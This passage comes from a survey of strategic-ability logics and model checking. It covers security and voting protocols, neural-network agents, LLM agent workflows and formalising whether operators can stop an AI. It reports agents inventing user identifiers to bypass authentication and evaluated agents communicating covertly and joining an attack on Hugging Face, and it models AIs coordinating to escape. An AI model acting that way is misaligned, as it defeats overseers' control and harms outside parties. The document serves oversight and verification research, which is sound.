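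The tools are also hard to compare. One of the few shared benchmarks is Castles, in which workers defend their own castle or attack others, and a typical question is whether the workers of two castles can defeat the third. *Approximating Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2015) compares results on Castles and another game, TianJi, but some data for a rival tool is missing. The earlier TianJi results also used a slightly different definition of ability. This matters because *Making Agents' Abilities Explicit* (2018) found that changing what each worker in Castles could see and remember affected both the checking time and the answers. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* concludes that its bounds do not work on the existing benchmarks, so its favourable timings come from other models.

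The number of states is a poor measure of difficulty, as the cake example with 29 states shows. Stoica and Stoica (2018), in *Generating an ATL Model Checker using an Attribute Grammar*, cite a comparison of two model checkers for ordinary temporal properties on storage software. The checker that uses decision diagrams handled 10¹⁵⁰ states but could not represent more than two processes. The checker that lists states handled 10⁸ states and managed three processes. Stoica and Stoica argue that decision diagrams suit hardware that runs in step, but often grow too large for software whose parts run independently.

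Deployed systems are much larger than any of these models. In the attacker-defender scenario, each server has three levels of access, two yes-or-no facts, six warning signs and one of three levels of suspicion for each of the two defenders. Adding a server therefore multiplies the number of possible states by 3 × 2² × 2⁶ × 3² = 6,912, although many of them can never occur. Five servers led to over a million states, and a company may have hundreds of servers.

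*STV+AGR* (2022) checks the parts of a system separately, using *assume-guarantee* reasoning. The tool checks that one part achieves its goal if the rest behaves in a certain way, and then that the rest does behave that way. This helps most when the parts affect each other in few ways. If an attacker can move from any server to any other, the description of how the rest may behave can become almost as large as the rest itself.

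## Voting and security protocols as a test of the method

Security protocols test whether strategic logics can describe real systems with several parties, whereas most of the games in the last section exist only to measure how fast model checkers run. The protocols have written rules, and their designers usually state which adversary they assume.

### Fair exchange

Suppose Alice and Bob want to sign a contract over a network. Neither wants to send a signature first, because the other could keep it and send nothing back. Splitting the signatures into many messages doesn't help, because one message must be the first to give somebody a complete contract, and its recipient can stop there. Most protocols therefore rely on a trusted third party.

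Kremer and Raskin proposed treating these protocols as games. In ATL, fairness for Alice is the formula

¬⟨⟨Bob, network⟩⟩F(Bob has the contract ∧ ¬⟨⟨Alice⟩⟩F Alice has the contract).

Fairness for Alice means that a cheating Bob and the network have no strategy that leads to a point where Bob has the contract and Alice can no longer ensure that she gets it. The network belongs to the coalition because it may delay messages at the worst moment for Alice. It must still eventually deliver messages to and from the third party, because otherwise it could cut Alice off forever and no protocol would be fair.

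An invented protocol shows how such a check finds a flaw.

1. Alice sends Bob a promise to sign.
2. Bob sends Alice his signature.
3. Alice sends Bob her signature.

If step 3 never happens, Bob can send Alice's promise and his own signature to the third party, which issues him a valid contract. The fairness formula is false for this protocol, and Bob's winning strategy is the attack, in which he receives the promise, skips step 2 and goes straight to the third party. He then has a contract, while Alice has followed the rules and has nothing. The third party can repair the protocol by sending Bob's signature to Alice whenever it issues a contract.

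The repaired protocol still gives Bob too much bargaining power. After step 1, he can complete the contract whenever he likes or let it lapse, and he can show Alice's promise to another customer to get a better offer. *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis for Digital Contract Signing* (2010) requires protocols to be *abuse-free*, so that no party can ever prove to an outsider that it has the power to abort the contract or to complete it. Taken literally, this is too strict, because anyone can abort a contract by never starting. The problem is a party with both powers at once:

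⟨⟨Bob⟩⟩F signed ∧ ⟨⟨Bob⟩⟩G ¬signed.

If Alice can cancel through the third party, Bob can no longer guarantee completion of the contract, because she may reach the third party before he does. The third party must then keep a record of cancellations, or Bob could obtain a contract that Alice believes she has cancelled.

*Assume-Guarantee Synthesis for Digital Contract Signing* uses such requirements to generate protocols instead of checking existing ones. It gives each signer and the third party a separate objective and shows that the protocol is fair if all of them meet their objectives. It also requires the protocol to make an exchange possible, because otherwise a protocol that never exchanges anything would count as fair.

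On a blockchain, a program can take the place of the third party. *On the specification and verification of atomic swap smart contracts* (2018) considers a contract through which Alice swaps her asset a for Bob's asset b. If Alice changes her mind after depositing a, her request to cancel takes time to reach the computers that maintain the blockchain, and Bob may complete the swap first. Alice therefore cannot guarantee that she gets a back. But if Bob completes the swap, she receives b, so the guarantee to check is that she ends up with either a or b.

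All these formulas assume that a cheat will do anything the rules allow. Suppose a protocol makes each party pay a deposit worth more than the item, and anyone who cheats loses the deposit. Bob would lose by cheating, but he still can, so the protocol fails the worst-case test. *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (2024) analyses fair exchange among agents who may be malicious but are rational. It finds that verification is tractable if the number of players is fixed, which suits protocols with only a few parties.

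### What secrecy means in an election

Belardinelli distinguishes three requirements for a voting system:

- **Ballot secrecy:** the system does not reveal how a voter voted.
- **Receipt-freeness:** the voter gets no information that she could use to prove to a coercer how she voted.
- **Coercion-resistance:** the coercer cannot become convinced of how she voted, even if she cooperates with him.

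*An Epistemic Approach to Coercion-Resistance for Electronic Voting Protocols* (2009) describes receipt-freeness as somewhat weaker than coercion-resistance. It also allows for degrees of coercion-resistance, because each protocol has its own assumptions and guarantees.

Logics with both ability and knowledge operators can express these requirements, but small differences between formulas matter a great deal. Suppose Ann votes red or blue, and Carl wants her to vote red. After the election, Carl decides whether to punish her. The table compares a secret ballot, from which Carl learns nothing, with a show of hands in front of him. In the formulas, "over" means the election has finished.

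| Requirement | Secret ballot | Show of hands |
|---|---|---|
| Ann can vote blue without Carl ever knowing: ⟨⟨Ann⟩⟩(F blue ∧ G ¬K_Carl blue) | true | false |
| Ann and Carl cannot make sure that Carl learns whether she voted red: ¬⟨⟨Ann, Carl⟩⟩G(over → (K_Carl red ∨ K_Carl ¬red)) | true | false |
| Ann and Carl cannot make sure that Carl knows if she has disobeyed: ¬⟨⟨Ann, Carl⟩⟩G((over ∧ ¬red) → K_Carl ¬red) | false | false |
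| Ann can avoid being punished without having voted red: ⟨⟨Ann⟩⟩G(¬punished ∨ red) | true | true |
| Ann can vote blue and escape punishment: ⟨⟨Ann⟩⟩(F blue ∧ G ¬punished) | false | false |

A useful definition of coercion-resistance should hold for the secret ballot and fail for the show of hands, and only the formulas in the top two rows do both.

The formulas in the second and third rows come from Jamroga, Kurpiewski and Malvone (2020), *Natural Strategic Abilities in Voting Protocols*, apart from a limit on the complexity of strategies. They offer the formula about disobedience as an alternative, on the grounds that a coercer need only detect that a voter has disobeyed. But Ann belongs to the coalition, so she can vote red and never disobey. This makes the condition inside the formula trivially true, and every voting system fails the test. The formula in the second row has a similar weakness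 if Ann can delay the end of the election forever, for example by repeatedly asking for a new ballot.

*STV+AGR* uses the fourth formula to test the tool. Ann can satisfy it by voting red, which is what Carl wants. The formula in the last row is too strong, because in the worst case Carl punishes Ann whatever she does. It would give the right answer for both elections if Carl punished her only when he knew she had disobeyed, but this is an assumption about his motives.

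Jamroga and colleagues caught one such mistake in their own work. They first expressed the voter's ability to check her vote as "she can reach a point where the check succeeds or she reports an error". That formula is true of any system that lets her report an error without checking anything, so they changed it to "the check succeeds or fails". In their work on agents without a common clock, they insist on making sure that "the property we think we are verifying is indeed the one being verified".

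### ThreeBallot

ThreeBallot is a paper voting system that uses no cryptography. Each voter fills in three ballots, marking her chosen candidate on two of them and every other candidate on one. Officials add up each candidate's marks and subtract the number of voters. If three of four voters choose a candidate, that candidate gets 3 × 2 + 1 = 7 marks, which leaves 7 − 4 = 3 votes. The voter takes home a copy of one ballot, and after the election she can check that it appears on a public board.

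In *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities*, Belardinelli, Condurache and colleagues (2022) built three models of the system for the model checker MCMAS. The first includes every order in which a voter's ballots can come out of the machine, the second sorts each voter's ballots, and the third keeps only the running totals. They prove that all three give an attacker the same abilities to learn people's votes, so a result for the smallest holds for the others. With four voters and two candidates, the models have about 170 trillion, 400 billion and 8 million states, respectively. The table gives the time in seconds to check whether the attacker can ever know how another person voted.

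| Voters | Candidates | Every order | Sorted | Totals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 14 | 8.3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 440 | 323 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 6,456 | 7,101 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 2 | not reported | not reported | 140 |

With three candidates, the sorted model had fewer states than the model with every order but took longer to check, because its decision diagrams were larger.

The results provide little evidence about coercion. The attacker in these models is an ordinary voter who does not pressure anyone, and the models leave out the copy that each voter takes home, which is the most obvious thing for a coercer to demand.

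The formulas also cause problems. As printed, the one for coercion is

⟨⟨attacker⟩⟩F((published ∧ voted) → the attacker knows her choice).

Before the officials publish anything, "published" is false, which makes the implication true, so the attacker "succeeds" immediately in every election. But Belardinelli and colleagues report that the formula is false in their tests with more than three candidates, so they probably checked a different formula.

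Even a corrected formula would be a weak test, because it checks only whether the attacker can *guarantee* learning the vote. Suppose the only voters are Ann, Bob and the attacker. If Ann and Bob vote the same way, the totals reveal both votes, but otherwise the attacker cannot tell who voted for whom. The attacker therefore has no strategy that guarantees learning Ann's vote, but may still learn it.

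The formula for anonymity has the opposite fault. It requires that there be no run on which the attacker ever knows how someone voted, so it is false in any election where everybody might choose the same candidate, however many voters there are. Belardinelli and colleagues exempt unanimous votes when they describe anonymity in words, but not in their formula.

Finally, MCMAS was unreliable when it had to restrict the attacker to uniform strategies, which prescribe the same action in states the attacker cannot tell apart. Some runs crashed, and others gave inconsistent results. For the two larger models, Belardinelli and colleagues mostly used an attacker with perfect information instead. If that attacker cannot succeed, neither can one restricted to uniform strategies, as with the upper bound described earlier.

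### How each extra voter adds to the model

The STV+AGR experiment used a simpler election, in which each voter picks one of two candidates and then decides whether to show her vote to a coercer. The tool checked the fourth formula in Ann's table for one of the voters. The whole system has 529 states with two voters and 12,167 with three, so each extra voter multiplies the number by 23. With four voters, the check ran out of memory.

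Assume-guarantee reasoning, which replaces the rest of the system with a simpler description, reduces the growth in states to a factor of 7 for each added voter. With this method, the tool finished in 0.8 seconds with four voters and 11 seconds with five. If the number of states kept growing by that factor, ten voters would need about 930 million states, compared with 41 trillion for the whole system.

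*STV+Reductions* (2021) concluded from case studies of voting systems that state-space explosion prevented verification of "anything but toy models", and *STV+AGR* (2022) still called practical verification infeasible. Researchers have also applied the method to the Selene voting protocol and to the Polish postal vote of 2020 (*Verification of the Socio-Technical Aspects of Voting*, 2022).

### Voters who follow simple rules

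Jamroga and colleagues took a different approach with vVote, which the Australian state of Victoria used in its 2014 election for remote voters and voters with disabilities. vVote is based on Prêt à Voter, a system whose ballots list the candidates in random order. The voter marks her choice, destroys the half with the names and keeps a copy of the other half. Without the names, a coercer who sees the copy cannot tell how she voted. After the election, she can compare her copy with the entry on a public board.

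This check protects the election only if enough people carry it out. Jamroga and colleagues therefore measured how complicated a voter's instructions have to be. They used natural strategies, which are short lists of rules, and measured the size of each list by counting the symbols in its conditions.

| What the voter does | Size of her strategy |
|---|---|
| Votes and compares her copy with the board | 12 |
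| The same, and completes the final step of the procedure | 15 |
| As above, comparing the serial number and the preferences separately | 17 |
| Completes the procedure with two optional checks at the polling station | 21 |
| Completes the procedure, comparing the copy symbol by symbol | 29 |

They wrote these strategies by hand and used the model checker UPPAAL to confirm that each one works. UPPAAL has no ability operator, so they first built each strategy into the model. Each check took at most a few seconds.

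The size of a strategy depends on how finely the model describes the voter's actions. The strategy for comparing the copy with the board has size 15, 17 or 29, although the physical task is the same. Sizes for two voting systems are therefore comparable only if both models use the same level of detail. Each size is also only an upper limit, since a shorter strategy may exist and there are too many possible strategies to try them all.

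Jamroga and colleagues also measured strategies for the coercer. They assigned size 16 to asking for a voter's vote and punishing her if she disobeys or refuses to show it, and size 6 to infecting a voting machine and replacing her vote. By this measure, hacking the machine is much easier than coercing the voter, because "infect" counts as a single action. Size measures how hard a plan is to remember, but an attacker's main difficulty is usually something else, such as money, skill or access.

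### Defenders who remove an attacker's options

An *attack graph* shows how an intruder could move through a computer network. Its nodes are positions the intruder can reach, and its edges are the steps between them. The question is whether a defender can keep the intruder away from certain nodes by blocking edges.

Obstruction Logic describes a defender who blocks edges before each of the intruder's moves. The edges reopen after the move. The cost of the blocked edges is limited in each round, whereas the budgets of resource-bounded ATL cover the whole run. *On Angels and Demons* (Catta, Galimullin and Mittelmann, 2026) introduces Strategic Deconstruction Logic, in which the defender removes edges permanently.

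In the example, a login page leads to an error page, a server module and an administration module, and the server module also leads to the administration module. With a limit of 2, the defender can keep a user who is not already in the administration module from ever reaching it by removing the edges to it from the login page and the server module.

Permanent removal helps when the defender has time to prepare. Suppose a junction has two doors into the administration module, each door costs 1 to block, and the defender's limit is 1 per round. If the doors reopen after each move, an intruder at the junction always finds one open. If they stay shut, the defender can shut one while the intruder is on the way and the other when the intruder arrives.

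Catta and colleagues also define a logic for an agent that adds edges, such as an engineer who gives users a way out of the error page, and a logic with both kinds of agent. Model checking is PSPACE-complete for the logics with one kind of agent. Their algorithm for the combined logic uses exponential memory.

As in the ATL\*AS experiment, the defender always sees where the intruder is, whereas a real defender often doesn't know an intruder is in the network.

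### What the models leave out

The knowledge operator ignores how much computation an agent needs to work something out. As a result, everyone who sees an encrypted vote on a public board counts as knowing the vote if the encrypted data is consistent with only one choice. To avoid this, modellers have to leave encrypted data out or treat it as meaningless to anyone without the key. ThreeBallot uses no encryption, so the problem does not arise, and the vVote model concentrates on the steps that matter to the voter.

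Small models of an election can exaggerate leaks, since a vote is easier to hide among thousands than among three. They can also miss attacks that work only when there are many candidates. In ThreeBallot, a coercer could tell a voter which marks to make on each ballot and then look for those ballots on the public board. With 2 candidates, a ballot has only 4 possible patterns, so other voters will probably produce the same ones. With 20 candidates there are about a million, and an unusual pattern identifies the voter.

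In the vVote model, voters can skip steps, including compulsory ones, but they never make a mistake when comparing two symbols. Jamroga and colleagues suggest adding a probability of error to each comparison. A voter who makes a mistake in 1% of comparisons would check a ten-symbol serial number and five preferences without error only 86% of the time.

### Compared with dedicated provers

Other tools have gone further with cryptographic protocols. According to *Model Checkers Are Cool* (2020), researchers have used the protocol prover Tamarin to verify that the voting systems Selene and Electryo are receipt-free. They have also used the proof assistant Coq to write a provably correct program for counting votes under the single transferable vote, and to develop a variant of the internet voting system Helios with a proof that voters can verify their votes. By comparison, the paper describes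 the model of Selene in the MCMAS study as simple.

Tamarin has rules for encryption and normally assumes an attacker who controls the network, though a person may have to guide Tamarin's proofs. Neither Tamarin nor Coq needs to list the states of one small election.

Belardinelli and colleagues argue that strategic logics separate the description of the system from the property to check, and can state directly that an attacker or a voter has a strategy. The second advantage matters most for coercion. Protocol provers usually need a person to supply the voter's method of deceiving the coercer, and then check that the coercer cannot tell deception from compliance. A strategic model checker can search for such a method, and if it finds none in a small model, the designer knows that the protocol needs changing before anyone attempts a general proof.

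## Systems with neural networks and language models

The games described so far have handwritten rules, including what each agent can observe and do in each state. Many agents now contain a *neural network*, a mathematical function whose numerical settings come from training on data. Nobody can tell what the network will do with a new input just by looking at these settings. The inputs are also usually real numbers, such as distances, so the game has infinitely many states. Researchers have solved this problem for small networks by translating the whole network into inequalities. Language models are far too large for that, so researchers assume that a model may output anything on a fixed list.

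### Turning a network into inequalities

Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, extend interpreted systems to agents with two parts. A neural network turns the state of the environment into a *percept*, and an ordinary program uses the percept and the agent's other information to determine which actions the agent may take. Each unit of the network is a ReLU, which calculates max(0, x), where x is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs.

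A ReLU either outputs 0 or passes x on unchanged, so a few linear inequalities can describe it exactly with the help of a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. For y = max(0, x) and a large constant M, one standard choice is

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ Mδ, y ≤ x + M(1 − δ).

If δ = 0, y must be 0, and if δ = 1, y must equal x. A *mixed-integer linear program* is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers for these programs either find values that satisfy all the constraints or show that none exist.

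Suppose a robot starts between 5 and 10 metres from an exit and, in each round, either stays put or moves 3 metres closer. The operator can stop it before it moves, but only while an alarm is on. The alarm is on when the network's output, max(0, 5 − x), is positive, where x is the robot's distance from the exit, so it is on whenever the robot is closer than 5 metres. The solver searches for a counterexample, a starting distance and series of moves that get the robot out. Because the operator can stop the robot once it is closer than 5 metres, escape takes a single move of at least 5 metres. With 3-metre moves, the solver's constraints describing an escape have no solution, so the operator can prevent escape from all of the infinitely many starting distances. With 6-metre moves there is a solution, such as a start at 5.5 metres.

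A counterexample has to defeat every strategy of the coalition, so the program contains a copy of the next state for each of the coalition's actions, and extra 0-or-1 variables encode the opponents' reply in each copy. With two actions per round, a five-round goal needs 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 copies, each with its own network calculations.

This kind of verification only works for goals with a deadline, such as "safe after k steps", because no algorithm can decide for every such system whether a goal without a deadline holds. With a deadline, the problem is still PSPACE-hard, and the best known method takes exponential time even if it can guess the values of the 0-or-1 variables.

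### Two aircraft on a collision course

Akintunde and colleagues tested their tool, VENMAS, on a prototype system for avoiding mid-air collisions. Every second, the system issues an advisory that limits which accelerations the pilot may choose. The system consists of nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and each network has 4 inputs, 7 hidden layers of 45 units and 9 outputs. In the test, two aircraft carry the system, and each pilot chooses between two accelerations.

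The main formula is ⟨⟨own⟩⟩Xᵏ safe, which means that the first pilot can ensure the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart vertically k seconds from now, whatever the other pilot does within the limits of that pilot's advisory. At the start, the first pilot's aircraft is descending and the other is climbing, both at 5 feet per second. The table gives the time in seconds to solve the whole problem as a single program.

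| Seconds ahead | Other aircraft 30 ft below | 10 ft above | 50 ft above | 90 ft above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 4.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 303 | 994 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 4 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 5 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 9.6 | 9.2 |

Splitting the problem into many smaller programs cut the 303 seconds to 59, but when the other aircraft was 50 or 90 feet above, a check that had taken three seconds took over an hour.

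The answers depend on the starting position, and some have little to do with the networks. Aircraft that start about 50 feet apart can be at most 74 feet apart one second later, even if both pilots accelerate away from each other as hard as the model allows. The formula is therefore false for k = 1, whatever advice the networks give. The horizon is also short for this problem, because the aircraft are 25 seconds from losing their horizontal separation, and their vertical separation matters at that point.

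The guarantee also assumes that the pilot's choice at each step can depend on the whole state, including the advisory the other pilot has just received. Akintunde and colleagues describe the setting as one of incomplete information, but their definition does not require uniform strategies. Finally, the solver works with rounded numbers and a small tolerance, so a "no solution" result is slightly weaker than a mathematical proof.

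### Later work on small networks

*Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) covers agents that consist entirely of a ReLU network. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) covers systems with any number of agents. Kouvaros and colleagues reduce the problem to checking systems with a bounded number of agents, and test the method on a guarding game in which individual and common interests conflict.

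*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) covers networks with memory and reduces the number of 0-or-1 variables. Before calling the solver, the method calculates bounds on the input of each ReLU. If the input can never be negative, the ReLU passes it on unchanged, and if it can never be positive, the output is 0, so neither case needs a 0-or-1 variable. The method checks temporal properties without ⟨⟨A⟩⟩.

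According to *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025), solver-based methods, including the one from 2020, cannot scale to large networks or inputs with many dimensions. The aircraft networks have 4 inputs each, whereas a colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has 3 million.

### Neural perception in games with chance

*Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) adds neural networks to the stochastic games of PRISM-games. Here too, a network handles perception and an ordinary program handles everything else, but the agents' internal states can change at random.

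In one example, two cars move around a 4 × 4 square with two parking spots. A network with one hidden layer of 10 ReLUs takes a car's exact coordinates and outputs one of 16 grid cells. The red car wants to park without a crash, and the blue car wants to crash into it. If the red car perceives that both cars are heading to its chosen spot and the blue car is closer, it picks a spot again at random. The red car earns 1,000 points for reaching its spot, or 500 if it crashes there, and loses 1,000 for a crash on the way. The game has no deadline, but points lose 40% of their value with each step of delay, so a reward ten steps away is worth only 0.6% of its full value.

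The positions are continuous, so Yan and colleagues divide them into finitely many regions. All positions in a region produce the same percepts and rewards, and each pair of actions leads from them to the same next regions. One calculation then covers the whole region, and value iteration works as in a finite game, except that the regions may need splitting again at each iteration. A prototype produced approximately optimal strategies for the parking game.

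These strategies may not suit real cars for two reasons. First, the model counts a crash only when the network assigns both cars to the same cell. It therefore ignores a collision across the border between cells, and if the cells are a metre wide, it can count a crash between cars more than a metre apart. Second, the strategies are also allowed to use the exact positions of both cars, although the agents are supposed to see through the network. Yan and colleagues allow this because no general algorithm exists for such games when agents see only part of the state.

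*Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) defines these games for any number of players. In *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022) look for equilibria among agents with different goals over a fixed number of rounds. They show that working backwards from the last round can produce arbitrarily bad equilibria.

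For example, this can happen in a two-round game without networks. The first round is the Prisoner's Dilemma from the start of this text. In the second, the players get 10 each if both choose *a*, 1 each if both choose *b*, and nothing otherwise. Working backwards, we pick the better second-round equilibrium, *a*, whatever happened before. Defecting in the first round then has no later penalty, so both players defect and each gets 1 + 10 = 11. But if the players plan to choose *b* after any defection, a defector gains 2 in the first round and loses 9 in the second. Cooperation is then an equilibrium, and each player gets 3 + 10 = 13. Yan and colleagues therefore use an approximate method that improves a whole plan step by step.

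### Language models as oracles

Language models have billions of parameters, too many to encode in this way. Researchers can instead model the software around them. Suppose an AI agent handles invoices. After reading an invoice, the language model may propose a payment, ask a question or finish, and the software pays only after a person has approved the proposal. A model checker can treat the language model as an *oracle*, which may return any of the three outputs at any time. The workflow then has only a handful of states, and the model checker can check that a payment never happens without approval.

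The oracle is a worst-case opponent like those in ATL, so a property that holds in the model holds for any language model if the workflow correctly lists every possible output and its effects.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing what language-model agents do. One of the tools, AgentProof, extracts workflow graphs from agents built with four common frameworks and checks graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. Of the 18 workflows it checked, 27% had structural defects and 55% failed a rule about human approval.

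Questions about what the agents themselves can achieve are harder. Suppose the agent has to enter a reference number it cannot find out. The oracle may output any number, including the right one, so in the model the agent has a strategy that succeeds, as with Frank's lucky guess. The table shows what we can conclude from a check of the invoice workflow, assuming the list of outputs is complete.

| Claim | If true in the model | If false in the model |
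|---|---|---|
| The approver can prevent a wrong payment | True of the real workflow | Unknown, since the real agent may never produce the harmful outputs |
| The agent can force a wrong payment | Unknown, since the real agent may not find the right outputs | The real agent cannot force one |
| The approver and the agent can together get the invoice paid correctly | Unknown, for the same reason | The workflow makes it impossible |

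To find out whether a real agent would succeed where the oracle can, we have to test it.

### What researchers have checked so far

Dantas and colleagues classify 13 of the 38 studies as based on temporal logic, a category in which they list LTL and several related logics that describe runs, but not ATL. They also find that existing work pays too little attention to collusion between agents. One study used LTL to check whether the tasks a language model had assigned to a team of robots would cause collisions or be done in the wrong order. AgentProof partly covers systems with several agents. Neither work analyzes what some of the agents could achieve against the others.

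These counts are approximate. When Dantas and colleagues repeated their search in September 2026, they found ten eligible studies that they had missed in May. They also found a newer tool that translates ordinary language into strategic temporal specifications, so this field is beginning to use logics of ability.

The verified plans have only 5 to 30 actions, whereas a realistic programming task may take hundreds. Tools like AgentProof need the complete workflow in advance, but most deployed agents decide each step as they go.

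Having a language model write the formal description is risky because a model checker given a wrong description may report that an unsafe system is safe. In one benchmark, 96.1% of the planning problems GPT-4o wrote in a formal language were valid, but only 24.8% had the intended meaning. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most such figures, including these and AgentProof's, as very low, because each comes from only one or two studies.

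### Why language-model agents are hard to model

In the workflow, an agent that can run commands on a computer has a single action, "run a command", which could do almost anything. If the modeller allows for every effect, almost nothing can be guaranteed. If the modeller lists only the expected effects, the guarantee doesn't cover unexpected ones. Blocking known bad actions doesn't solve the problem. In one study that Dantas and colleagues discuss, a filter stopped up to 94% of the unsafe actions of agents handling customer transactions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents made up user identifiers to get past authentication.

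**Unknown goals.** Rational verification needs a formula for each agent's goal. Suppose a company instructs an agent to resolve customers' complaints. Its goal might be F solved or F closed. An agent with the second goal can achieve it by closing complaints without solving them, so the two formulas lead to different equilibria. The instruction does not determine which formula describes the agent's behaviour, and it may be that neither does.

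A language model's output depends on its *prompt*, all the text it has received so far, which may include web pages and messages from other agents. The same agent can therefore behave differently at the same point in the workflow if its prompt is different. Including the prompt in the state is impractical because a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts that are 1,000 items long.

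**Unmodelled channels.** The two operators in the earlier example, who each see one digit of a code, cannot be sure of entering each other's digit unless they share information. If two AI agents are in the same position and the model isolates them, a model checker will report that they lack this ability. That does not show that the real agents lack it if the modeller has overlooked a channel, such as a place where one can leave a note for the other.

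Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation exchanged messages on an unapproved board, although they were supposed to have no contact with each other. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that many of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A model of the evaluation that treated the agents as isolated would have been wrong about what they could do together.

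A stricter property would have been less sensitive to the missing channel. "No run leads to the code being entered" is false even without communication, because the agents may guess the digits they cannot see. An engineer who checked this property would have known that secrecy depended on the agents not guessing correctly. But even a worst-case check covers only the actions in the model, and the attack reached a company outside the evaluation.

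### What would count as progress

Existing ATL tools could analyse workflows that involve several language-model agents. Workflow graphs with 5,000 nodes are small compared with the games of over a million states that these tools have handled, although tracking each agent's situation would make the graphs larger. An engineer could check whether all the AI agents together can force a payment without approval. If they cannot, no smaller group can either. Otherwise, the engineer can look for the smallest group that can. The engineer might find, for example, that any two of five agents can bypass the approver, which checking each agent separately would not reveal.

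It would also help to enforce the models' assumptions. Agent-C, another tool in the review, restricts a language model as it generates text so that it never produces a tool call that breaks a rule. With GPT-5, compliance with the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of useful results from 66.1% to 70.6%. For calls that pass through such software, the list of possible actions is complete by construction. The run-time filters on messages between negotiating agents, described earlier, take a similar approach. Isolation also needs to be enforced, and tested with serious attempts to break it.

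Engineers can test how much depends on an assumption they cannot enforce. For example, after proving a guarantee, they could add a message channel between every pair of agents and run the check again. If the guarantee fails, its users are relying on the agents being unable to communicate.

A model could use probabilities estimated from records of real behaviour instead of assuming that the oracle is always lucky. ProbGuard, also in the review, builds a simple probabilistic model from an agent's past runs and uses it to warn of likely violations. In driving tests, it warned up to 15.84 seconds before a violation, without false alarms. These estimates are only reliable while the agent keeps behaving as it did in the records, so a fair test would use new prompts and opponents that try to exploit the agent.

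For small networks, a convincing next step would be to check the aircraft scenario over all 25 seconds, with pilots who know only what their instruments show.

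## Whether human control over AI can be stated as an ability

A person who oversees an AI system has to rely on what her instruments show. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) cites the International AI Safety Report's definition of control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it if it behaves in unwanted ways. This definition is close to an ATL formula, but a useful formula has to include much more than the ability to halt the system.

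### From "can stop it now" to a useful requirement

The simplest requirement is ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩X stopped, "the operator can stop the system in the next round". It is true in *running*. But it would also be true if she were about to lose the stop button, so the requirement should cover later states as well:

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩X stopped.

This means that, whatever anyone does, the operator can always stop the system in the next round. It is false in the running game, because if the AI leaves while she waits, it escapes and she can no longer stop it. Replacing ∅ with "operator" changes the meaning to say that she can *make sure* she always has this ability. That formula is true, but only because she can stop the system in the first round, as in the example of the car in the garage.

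To exclude this solution, the requirement has to mention the work that the system should do. Suppose the designer makes leaving slower. If the AI leaves while the operator waits, the game now moves to a new state, *leaving*, where she has one more round to stop the system before it escapes. The requirement

⟨⟨operator⟩⟩(G ¬escaped ∧ (G ¬leaving → G running))

means that she has a strategy that prevents escape and also lets the system run forever if it never starts to leave. She does: wait in *running* and stop in *leaving*. The original game has no *leaving* state, so there the formula would require her to keep the system running forever, which she cannot do.

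| The operator... | Original game | Game with a slower exit |
|---|---|---|
| can stop the system in the next round | true | true |
| can always do so, whatever anyone does | false | false |
| can make sure that she can always do so | true | true |
| can prevent escape without stopping a system that never starts to leave | false | true |

All this assumes that she can see the state. If her panel looks the same in *running* and *leaving*, the last requirement fails in both games. A strategy that ever stops the system without a warning would also stop a system that would have worked forever, and a strategy that never stops it lets it escape. The requirement should therefore use subjective ability, meaning that she has a strategy she knows will work. She has to be able to notice that something is wrong and know the stop code.

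She also has to be fast enough. If the system starts to leave d rounds before it escapes, and a stop takes r rounds to work, she can wait for a warning only if r ≤ d. Her attention is limited too. Suppose leaving takes ten hours, she can detect it only by inspecting a system, and she can inspect 20 systems an hour. She can then guard at most 200 systems, however good the stop button is. Resource-bounded ATL can express such limits. Overman and Bayati, following the same safety report, attribute "passive" loss of control, in which no AI is trying to evade anyone, either to decisions that become too numerous or complex to oversee or to unwarranted trust.

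Finally, the goal should include whatever must still be true once the AI has stopped. If the AI runs a power grid, the operator may be able to stop it and able to keep the lights on, but unable to do both at once. In that case ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩X stopped is true, but ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩X(stopped ∧ lights on) is false.

### What the AI systems must be unable to do

The converse requirement is that the AI systems cannot force a harmful outcome even if they all work together: ¬⟨⟨all AI systems⟩⟩F harm.

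What a check can rule out depends on how the harm is described. Wang proves that a coalition that cannot ensure a weak goal cannot ensure a stronger one either, so showing that AI systems cannot force an escape also shows that they cannot force one through the north gate. But a coalition that cannot ensure the stronger goal may still be able to ensure the weaker one. Suppose two AI systems play the game with two gates and each tries a different gate. They cannot force an escape through either particular gate, because the operator may guard it, but they can force an escape through one or the other, because she can guard only one. An engineer who checks each gate separately would miss that they can force an escape.

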